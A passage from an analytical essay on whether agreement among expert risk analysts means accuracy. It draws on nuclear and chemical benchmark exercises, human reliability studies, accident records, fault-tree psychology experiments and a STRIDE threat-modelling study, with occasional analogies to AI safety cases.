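The differences were large enough to affect planning decisions. French planners draw zones around a plant based on the distance at which a given accident would be lethal. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's results implied a zone of 570 metres and another's a zone of 3,800 metres. Planners who use risk contours would have faced a similar problem. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average distance at which a permanent resident would run a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

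Despite the spread in their estimates, all the teams would have judged the fictional site unacceptable under the Dutch criterion for accidents with many victims. The criterion allows an accident affecting ten people to happen once in 100,000 years, and at that frequency the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000 people. This was an easy case because the organisers had assumed a dense population. A real plant close to the limit could pass or fail depending on which team its owner hired.

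The next chemical exercise was closer to the work of a safety case reviewer. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how national teams from central and eastern Europe all reviewed the same existing analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol, from the point of view of a government inspector. This design tests whether reviewers raise the same objections to one analyst's work. It may also overstate their agreement, since they all start from that analyst's list of scenarios.

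### Six models of one protection system

In ASSURANCE, structural differences were mixed up with differences in data and in how the teams defined the accidents. A later nuclear exercise, DIGMAP, removed most of the non-structural differences. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran it from 2017 to 2021, and *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Six organisations independently modelled a fictional reactor's digital protection system, which reads the plant's sensors and starts the emergency systems. They all used the same starting event (a loss of the main feedwater supply), the same model of the pumps and valves, and the same invented failure rates.

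The protection system has four divisions in separate places, each able to do the same job. Every division contains two subsystems, A and B, which control different safety functions. With this much redundancy, independent failures rarely disable the whole system. The main threat is a common cause failure, such as a fault in software that all the divisions run.

Analysts handle this by sorting components into common cause groups, each containing components that they think a single cause could disable together. Suppose two redundant components each fail on demand with probability 0.001. If the analyst treats them as independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the analyst puts them in one group and assumes that a tenth of failures affect the whole group, the probability is about 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher.

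At first, each team in DIGMAP defined its own groups of modules. A team could put all the processor modules in one group, separate the modules that read sensors from those that issue commands, or group only modules that handle the same signals. According to Porthin and colleagues, these choices produced "an extreme variability of results", large enough to hide everything else they wanted to compare. The participants therefore agreed on one conservative set of groups.

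The teams still disagreed about whether one cause could disable subsystems A and B together. Porthin and colleagues saw merit in both views and had every team calculate both versions. The table gives core damage per 100,000 reactor years. It gives failures of the shutdown signal per 10,000 demands if A and B can fail together, and per 10 million demands if they are independent.

| Team | Basic events in model | Core damage, A and B can fail together | Core damage, A and B independent | Signal failures, A and B can fail together | Signal failures, A and B independent |
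|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 6.33 | 5.08 | 2.50 | 2.76 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 3.21 | 1.64 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 6.28 | 5.09 | 2.38 | 3.26 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 7.78 | 5.09 | 5.40 | 3.40 |
| ÚJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 7.30 | 5.10 | 4.50 | 1.20 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 6.32 | 5.08 | 2.37 | 2.53 |

With the shared groups, the highest core damage frequency is only 1.24 times the lowest. This range is much narrower than those in ASSURANCE, but most of the total comes from the pumps and valves, for which every team used the same model. If A and B are independent, the protection system contributes very little and the total is about 5.1. Subtracting each team's total under this assumption from its main result leaves the part that the team modelled itself, which ranges from about 1.2 to 2.7, a ratio of 2.3. The teams' results for the shutdown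 signal differ by the same ratio.

The remaining differences had identifiable causes. The largest came from how the teams modelled a group of 16 modules that read the sensors. A group of that size has more than 65,000 possible combinations of two or more failures, too many for the teams' software to handle. NRG and ÚJV treated any shared failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16. Most such failures would not disable the system, so this shortcut made the modules about ten times as important as they were in the other models. EDF and VTT worked through the combinations in a spreadsheet, and KAERI merged the modules into eight pairs.

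ÚJV also treated the agreed software failure probability as a total to divide among the modules, while most of the others applied it to each module separately. The participants had not noticed when they agreed on the number that it could be read either way.

The size of the model made little difference to the core damage frequency. EDF's model has 64 basic events and KAERI's has 2,664, yet their results differ by less than 1%. Porthin and colleagues conclude that the level of detail is a matter of preference, as long as the analyst understands the system well enough to know what to leave out. This supports comparing trees by their cut sets and assumptions, not by their size.

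Teams that reached similar totals could still disagree about the causes. VTT and GRS put the probability that the whole protection system fails at 2.4 and 3.2 in 10,000. Software accounts for about two thirds of that probability in VTT's model but about 3% in GRS's, because GRS assumed that software faults were much less likely to affect several modules at once. Engineers who followed VTT's model would therefore work on the software first, while those who followed GRS's would work on the hardware.

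### Knowledge or convention

Some of the convergence in these exercises reflects real learning. In DIGMAP, the comparison exposed clear mistakes, such as misread units in the reliability data, and the teams corrected them. It also gave them good reason to believe that a small model can replace a large one. In ASSURANCE, the length of a pipe was a factual question that a longer conversation with the plant's staff could have settled.

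Other agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the teams drew on the same sources. In the second round of ASSURANCE, three teams gave exactly the same frequency for a leak from the feed pipe, 9 in 10 million a year. An analyst gets this figure by applying a generic rate of one rupture per 10 million metres of pipe a year to 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. The three teams probably all looked up this rate, which would make their figures one estimate rather than three independent ones. Capture-recapture has the same problem when the experts trained together.

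The common cause groups in DIGMAP are closer to a convention. Participants adopted them to compare the rest of their models, not because they had new evidence about how digital equipment fails. The resulting agreement proves little. The six teams' figures for the shutdown signal stayed within a factor of three of one another under either assumption about A and B, but changing the assumption moved every team's figure by a factor of between about 700 and 3,800. If all six had adopted the same assumption from the start, they would have agreed just as closely on an answer that might be wrong by three orders of magnitude.

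Porthin and colleagues write that the most appropriate assumptions remain an open question, and that the shared parameters rest mainly on experience with older analogue equipment. They find it hard to argue against treating identical copies of a program as certain to fail together, since nobody can say exactly what would make one copy fail and not another. They also point out that A and B do different jobs, which might justify assuming some independence. An AI developer faces much the same choice when it uses one model to monitor another and has to decide how much their similar training raises the chance that both fail at once.

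A convention is still worth adopting, because regulators have to compare plants and can't do so if each analyst draws the boundaries differently. A conservative convention can also let them reach a decision without resolving the factual disagreement, since a plant that meets its limit under the pessimistic assumption would also meet it under the optimistic one. The Ispra exercises were meant from the beginning to lead to consensus procedures as well as to measure uncertainty. But a later reader who sees six results within 25% of one another may mistake that agreement for a measure of how much the experts know.

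Checking the results against experience would settle the matter, but this is rarely possible. A large ammonia tank may not rupture during the working lives of the people who estimated its risk. Human reliability is a partial exception, since researchers have tested predictions of operators' errors in simulators. In *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) concluded that researchers could test whether quantitative risk assessments have the properties that engineers and regulators expect of them, but that good evidence was not available. They add that if the assessments do make plants safer, the benefit may come from the systematic search for sources of risk and not from the numbers.

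That would make the early disagreements the most useful product of a benchmark exercise, but agreeing on a convention tends to erase them. DIGMAP preserved one of its disagreements by publishing results with and without shared failures of A and B, much as seismologists keep rival models in a logic tree. It did not do this for the teams' original common cause groups. Porthin and colleagues say these groups varied greatly but give no figures, so readers can see how closely the teams agreed after adopting the convention but not how far apart they were before.

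## Whether agreement between experts means accuracy

Benchmark exercises measure how far teams differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. A wide spread does prove that someone is wrong: if the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, at least one team must be off by a factor of ten or more. But if every team gives the same figure, they could all still be wrong by any amount. To measure the error, researchers have to compare predictions with outcomes, as they have done for the actions of reactor operators and, less conclusively, for reactor accidents.

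### Predicting operators' mistakes

In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts estimate the chance that people will fail at a task, and the results become basic events in a reactor's trees. For the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), thirteen teams predicted how licensed operators would handle emergencies in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. Almost all the teams used different methods. Fourteen crews faced two kinds of emergency, each in a simple and a complicated version. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

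One emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to make steam. In the simple version, all fourteen crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. When some of the radiation readings also failed, seven did not. The teams' predictions for the burst-tube tasks differed by a factor of up to about 100, even after excluding the highest and lowest prediction for each task. For the other emergency, a loss of the steam generators' water supply, the factor was ten or slightly more. No method was consistently more cautious or optimistic than the rest.

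The teams also shared some mistakes. In the complicated version of the water supply emergency, false water-level readings hid the need for emergency cooling. Seven of the ten crews with usable results did not start the cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Most teams had put the chance of this failure above 0.1, but many of their figures were still too low. All seven crews then started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. Many teams had overestimated the chance of failure at this second stage, and as a group they tended to rate it as harder than the first.

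The second error arose partly because most teams used a standard dependence model. This model raises the estimated chance of a second failure after a first, for example because the same crew is following the same procedure. The NRC suggests that analysts should also consider how new information and changing conditions help a crew recover. Anyone who had seen only the predictions could have wrongly concluded, from the teams' similar ordering of the two stages, that the teams knew the correct order.

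The simulator results were a much weaker test of predictions for easy tasks than for hard ones. When all fourteen crews succeed, the 90% range for the true failure probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 are both consistent with the result. By contrast, when seven out of ten crews fail, the top of the range is only about twice the bottom.

Only one method at Halden was used by more than one team, so the researchers could not easily separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. For *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) therefore assigned two or three teams to each of four methods, nine teams in all. The teams visited an American plant and interviewed its trainers before predicting how four crews would perform in its simulator. They still disagreed significantly about every task, though less than the Halden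 teams had. Some analysts had taken part in both studies, so they may have learned from the first. Teams using the ASEP method gave somewhat more consistent figures than teams using SPAR-H.

In several cases, teams using the same method reached similar probabilities for different reasons. They disagreed about what would make the crews fail, and about how much of the risk came from diagnosing the problem versus carrying out the response. Forester and colleagues trace some of these differences to how the teams broke the tasks into steps, a small-scale structural disagreement that the similar probabilities partly hid.

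### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Researchers can't repeatedly cause core melts, so tests of whole reactor trees have to rely on the operating record. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full PRA of American commercial reactors. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

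The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) supported the use of fault trees and event trees but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the risk estimate was too high or too low. The analysts had inflated it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, but had probably also underestimated common cause failures. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

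That limit was weak. If no accident happens in n reactor-years, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, which rules out only rates above one accident per 100 reactor-years. They also mentioned about 2,000 reactor-years in the US Navy, but questioned their relevance. Including them would lower the limit to about one accident per 770 reactor-years, still far above the study's estimate.

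The industry's research body, EPRI, replied that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. A later article, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the estimate with three records: American commercial reactors, light water reactors worldwide, and the worldwide reactors plus the US Navy's. It concluded that the study's median was too low by a factor of four at most, which implies a rate of no more than about one in 5,000 per reactor-year. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence in that limit would require 15,000 reactor-years without a melt, many more than existed at the time. The claim therefore seems to need a weaker standard of proof, or an assumption that the good record would continue.

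The study did better at identifying which accidents mattered. It named small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. Six months after their report, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted following a loss of feedwater, a stuck-open valve and operator errors.

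### Near misses as evidence

Lewis's group had recommended that the NRC analyse accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. For each event, an analyst uses an event tree to estimate the probability that it would have ended in core damage. The sum of these probabilities, divided by the number of reactor-years, gives an accident rate. For example, ten events in 100 reactor-years, each with a probability of 0.01, would give a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.

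Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 event reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, classed 169 as precursors and judged 52 significant. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts. Severe core damage is a broader category than a melt, and Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

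Many of the inputs agreed much better than the totals. The frequencies of starting events and the failure probabilities of safety functions were often within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study. In an NRC memorandum, *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983) attributes the significant differences between precursor estimates and probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) partly to common cause failures and subtle interactions that PRAs could not yet model.

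The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the precursor estimate was thirty times too high. It argued that the event trees did not match the plants' equipment and gave operators too little credit. It also assumed that repairs made after past accidents had worked. It counted reactor-years into 1982 but did not add the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which by itself lowers the rate.

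After the reviews, the precursor analysts reduced their range to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The average of the PRAs published by then was about 0.3, still 4 to 12 times lower. Minogue considered the two estimates "not inconsistent" if three events were left out: Three Mile Island, a cable fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, and an incident at Rancho Seco in 1978, when a dropped light bulb cut power to instruments. Leaving them out makes sense for a forecast if the repairs worked, but it is a poor test of the original trees because it removes the events they handled worst. Minogue writes that Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier PRAs had not covered, and that PRAs did not model harmful operator actions well, such as those at Three Mile Island.

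### Counting the accidents

By 2018 the world had about 15,000 reactor-years of experience. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count five core damage accidents at commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. They note disputes over whether Fukushima should count three times and whether Chernobyl, a Soviet design, should count at all. The table shows how much the count matters for predicted rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years, the usual limits for old and new plants respectively. The probabilities assume that accidents are independent.

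| What counts | Accidents | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% | Less than 1 in a million |
| Fukushima once | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 19% | 0.05% |
| Fukushima once, no Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 44% | 1% |

The top row overstates the evidence by counting the three accidents at Fukushima separately, since one tsunami caused them all. The observed rate in the bottom row is slightly too low because it leaves out the accident in a Soviet design but still includes the reactor-years of those designs. A historical average of one in 100,000 looks implausible however the accidents are counted, but one in 10,000 is hard to reject unless each reactor's accident is counted separately.

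Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. The table supports this conclusion for the lowest predictions but not for all of them. A worldwide average is also an imperfect test of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because a PRA applies to one plant at one time.

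Researchers disagree about how much nuclear safety has improved. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and find little or no learning from past accidents, depending on which database they use. They relied on lists from a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, instead used precursors (events that could have led to core damage) at American reactors. They find that the core damage rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island and is now below one per 10,000 reactor-years, in line with current probabilistic risk assessments.

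Precursors provide much more data than accidents do. However, this check is only partly independent, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each event came to core damage. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi shows how experts can agree on a tree and all leave out the same things. According to the National Academies (2014), the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) that Japanese plants submitted for their licences covered only internal events, which are accidents that start with a failure inside the plant. Most of the analysis stopped at core damage, with some attention to what happened next. Each PRA considered a single reactor, except for any systems it shared with neighbouring reactors.

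Analysts were familiar with the middle of the accident sequence. A reactor that loses its grid connection depends on diesel generators to power its cooling, and if they fail too, the core eventually overheats. Minogue's list of significant American precursors includes events at two plants, in 1971 and 1978, that lost outside power and also had trouble with a diesel generator.

The Japanese PRAs left out the cause that linked these failures. The plant's defences could withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres, according to *A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011). The waves were higher, and they flooded the diesel generators, the electrical switchgear and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling. In a tree of internal events, losing all the generators takes several separate failures or a shared fault. With the grid already down, a large enough flood disables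 all the generators by itself, and it can do so at several reactors at once. At the neighbouring Daini plant, which also flooded, one of four outside power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage.

Two Japanese teams working within the usual scope could have drawn identical trees. Capture-recapture would then have estimated that no routes were missing.

However, TEPCO, the plant's owner, had considered the danger of a tsunami. In 2006 it submitted a trial probabilistic tsunami analysis that used its Fukushima sites as the example. In 2007 and 2008 it checked wave heights based on work by two prefectures and found them within its own design estimate. Another trial calculation, based on a 2002 opinion by the government's earthquake research headquarters, gave a flood height of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO treated that result as hypothetical and did not raise its defences in time.

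A reviewer could have found this gap by checking what the PRAs excluded, without drawing an alternative tree. It would have been harder to persuade the plant's owner that the excluded event was likely enough to matter.

### Why rare harms are hard to check

Even between independent teams, agreement is better evidence of accuracy when it is about frequent events. Pump failures and losses of grid power are common enough for analysts to correct a bad estimate. The total for a whole tree also depends on rare combinations, dependences between failures and routes that may be missing, which the operating record tests least.

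To show with 95% confidence that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, we would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a case. That would take the world's 400 or so reactors 75 years, or 750 years if the limit were once in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers would rebuild or replace the plants in the meantime. In 1983, Minogue already considered most published probabilistic risk assessments obsolete because owners had fixed the weaknesses the assessments revealed. AI developers replace their models within months, so they have even less time to build a record for any one system.

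## Experiments on fault trees and security threat models

Experiments can measure how much a tree affects the people who use it, even though operating records rarely show which of two trees is closer to the truth. Researchers give different people different trees for the same harm and compare their estimates. Psychologists have done this with car faults and medical diagnoses. Security researchers more often give several teams the same software and method, then count the threats each team finds.

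### A car that fails to start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its main figures. The top event was a car failing to start and delaying its driver by at least a minute. The full tree had six branches, each divided into more specific causes, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and their estimates had to total 100.

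One group of college students saw the full tree. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. A bad ignition stops a car whether or not the tree mentions it, so students with a pruned tree should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average percentage of failures that each group assigned to each branch.

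| Branch | 93 students, full tree | 29 students, first pruned tree | 26 students, second pruned tree | 13 mechanics, full tree | 16 mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – | 41 | 48 |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 | 11 | – |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – | 10 | 23 |
| Ignition | 14 | – | 34 | 25 | – |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 | 3 | – |
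| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 22 |
| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | | 47 | 61 | | 44 |

Students who saw the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the branches that the first pruned tree hid. Among students who saw that pruned tree, "All other problems" gained only 6 of those points, and the rest went to the branches that were still visible. The second pruned tree hid branches worth 53 points, of which "All other problems" gained 15.

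The figures in the last row come from other people's judgments, not garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with one another but not which group was closer to the truth.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference could be chance. But in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, though they still failed to adjust fully for the omitted branches.

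Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. The second effect is more worrying for a safety decision. Misjudging each route's share of the risk may lead a developer to work on the wrong route first, but underestimating the total risk may lead it to release a system it should have held back.

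### Why "other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that causes come to mind less easily when the tree doesn't show them. Ambiguity arises when a cause could belong to more than one branch. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a corroded cable under "battery". Credibility means that people may assume whoever drew the tree included all the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

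The three explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is availability, it helps to ask experts to list more causes before they estimate probabilities. If it is ambiguity, the branches need clearer definitions. Credibility is harder to address, because trusting the tree is often reasonable. A driver can expect a mechanic's chart to cover the common faults, but a reviewer has less reason to expect this of a developer's list of AI risks, because nobody has enough experience of such harms to know which routes are common.

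Another possible cause is a habit of spreading probability evenly. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever events they are asked about. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little. A simple version of this idea is

Judged share = w × (1 ÷ n) + (1 − w) × believed share

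where n is the number of listed events and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

This habit can't explain the car experiment by itself. The pruned trees had four branches, so an equal share was 25%. A person who believed that "all other problems" deserved 47% but drifted towards equal shares would have given it between 25% and 47%. All three groups with pruned trees gave it less than 25%, so they must have overlooked some of the missing causes, counted them elsewhere, or trusted the tree too much.

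### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

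P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. If A is a general description and A₁ and A₂ are the separate possibilities that make it up, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can therefore add support but not remove it. Suppose an expert considers whether someone will steal an AI model within a year, and the support is 2 for theft and 8 for no theft. The judged probability is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If a colleague then describes theft as "theft by an insider, by hackers or through a supplier", and the three parts have supports of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the probability rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 0.27, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the model's security.

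The effect also works in the other direction. If the colleague instead lists the safeguards that would prevent a theft, and this raises the support for "no theft" from 8 to 12, the probability of theft falls to 2 ÷ 14, or 0.14. A safety case could make a system look safer in the same way if it describes every safeguard in detail but the dangers only in general terms.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and said that she had only one condition. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first half gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second half gave the same possibilities, now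 divided into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first half and 16% in the second.

In another test, 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving it, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The four groups' averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

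One objection is that the physicians may have assumed nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they had told the Tel Aviv physicians that other doctors were judging other outcomes. They also gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students, asking half for the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people overestimated whatever they were asked about, this sum should also have been well above 100%.

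The theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both below and above one. Tversky and Koehler also report that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking about frequencies doesn't remove the problem, since the car experiment asked about "every 100 times" and still produced large errors.

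The effect can change decisions as well as numbers. In a further test by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

### Two experts who split a harm differently

These results mean that two experts with the same beliefs can report different numbers because they drew different trees. Suppose both believe that insiders cause 20% of successful attacks on a company. One expert divides attackers into insiders and outsiders. The other splits outsiders into criminals, activists and foreign states, which makes four branches including insiders. If both have a pull of 0.3 towards equal shares, the first expert will put the insiders' share at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 29%,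 and the second at 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 21.5%. Someone who compared only these two figures would record a parameter disagreement, although the whole difference came from the structure of the trees.

Differences between experts' total probability estimates are harder to interpret. Suppose one expert lists three routes to a harm and estimates a total probability of 0.03, while another lists eight and estimates 0.06. The first expert may have missed some real routes. But the longer list may also have made the second expert overestimate routes that the first had already counted under broader headings. Showing the first expert the longer tree would not settle this, because their estimate could rise for either reason. It would help to ask the first expert whether they had already counted each extra route.

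Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at the same level of detail. For two experts on AI risk, this means agreeing on a common list of routes before comparing numbers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models each judgment as a mixture of real support and a prior belief, to find ways to reduce the effect of how events are divided.

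However, more detail does not always make an estimate more accurate. If the Tel Aviv physicians' four answers had been estimates for four routes to a harm, an analyst who added them up would have overstated the total by about two thirds. An analyst could notice the error in the patient's outcomes because their probabilities had to sum to 100%, but the probabilities of routes to a harm have no fixed sum. An expert with a short tree may therefore underestimate the risk while an expert with a long one overestimates it, and the true figure could lie between their estimates.

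The wording of the question can affect estimates even more than the tree does. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with heart attacks die, and its average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and its answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. A hundredfold difference between two experts' estimates may therefore come entirely from how the questions were worded, so anyone who compares published estimates has to check what each expert was asked.

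### Fifty-seven students and a newspaper system

The psychologists gave people ready-made fault trees and studied the numbers they assigned to the branches, but in security the larger problem is finding the branches. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, notes which kinds of threat apply to each part, and then works through a catalogue of 12 ready-made threat trees to see which attacks are possible.

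In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 final-year master's students in computer science used the technique. The students analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, working from about 50 pages of documentation. They had three 2.5-hour lectures, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version without security controls. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with controls on who could log in and what they could do.

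| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats found per hour, not counting time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

Most of what the teams reported was correct, but they missed about two thirds of the threats, even though they had a catalogue that listed them all. Scandariato and colleagues counted a catalogued threat as missed if it applied to the system but the team gave no example of it.

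The count weights every kind of threat equally. A team that found all the serious threats but skipped the minor ones would score badly, even though its analysis might be more useful than a longer one. The course did not cover risk assessment, so the results don't show how dangerous the missed threats were.

The averages don't show the large differences between teams. In the first two years, each team chose which part of the system to analyse. The next table groups the ten teams by that choice.

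| Part of the system | Correct threats, by team | Incorrect threats, by team |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 | 2, 5, 15 |
| Journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 | 7, 2, 1, 3 |
| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 | 4, 4, 6 |

The teams had to give only one example of each kind of threat, so about 60 kinds applied in each case. The choice of part can't explain the whole spread, since the three teams that looked at readers and advertisers found between 15 and 53 threats. The overlap between the shortest and longest of these three lists is at most 15 ÷ 53, or 0.28, and it is lower if the shortest list contains anything missing from the longest.

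Scandariato and colleagues did not publish the overlaps between teams, but they looked for patterns in the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. If so, a second team would help substantially. Two teams that each found a random 36% of the threats would together find 1 − 0.64 × 0.64, or 59%, and three would find 74%. The overlap between any two would average about 0.22. These figures are too optimistic if some threats are harder for everyone to find, and the teams did miss almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

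Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team worked, which averaged 25 person-hours in the first two years, and the number of correct threats it found. Teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The students generally considered the method easy or of normal difficulty, and seem not to have realised how much they had missed. In the car experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also failed to realise how much was missing.

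The two researchers who marked the ten teams' reports agreed much more easily, differing on fewer than 4% of the 260 reported threats when they worked separately. If each accepted about 81% of the threats, Cohen's kappa would be at least 0.87. They had decided together beforehand which threats in the catalogue applied, which accounts for some of this agreement. Even so, two people can probably agree on whether a proposed attack is realistic much more easily than they can think of the same attacks. A safety case reviewer who checks only the listed routes is doing the easier task of judging attacks that someone else has proposed.

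### What a checklist adds and what it changes

The third-year teams listed security requirements before and after they used STRIDE, which gives some idea of what the method contributed. Before using it, all four teams neglected authentication, which is how a system checks who its users are, although the instructors had explicitly asked for it. The teams assumed some form of it existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, protected connections and login sessions that expire. They also considered, for the first time, how the system could prove its own identity to customers.

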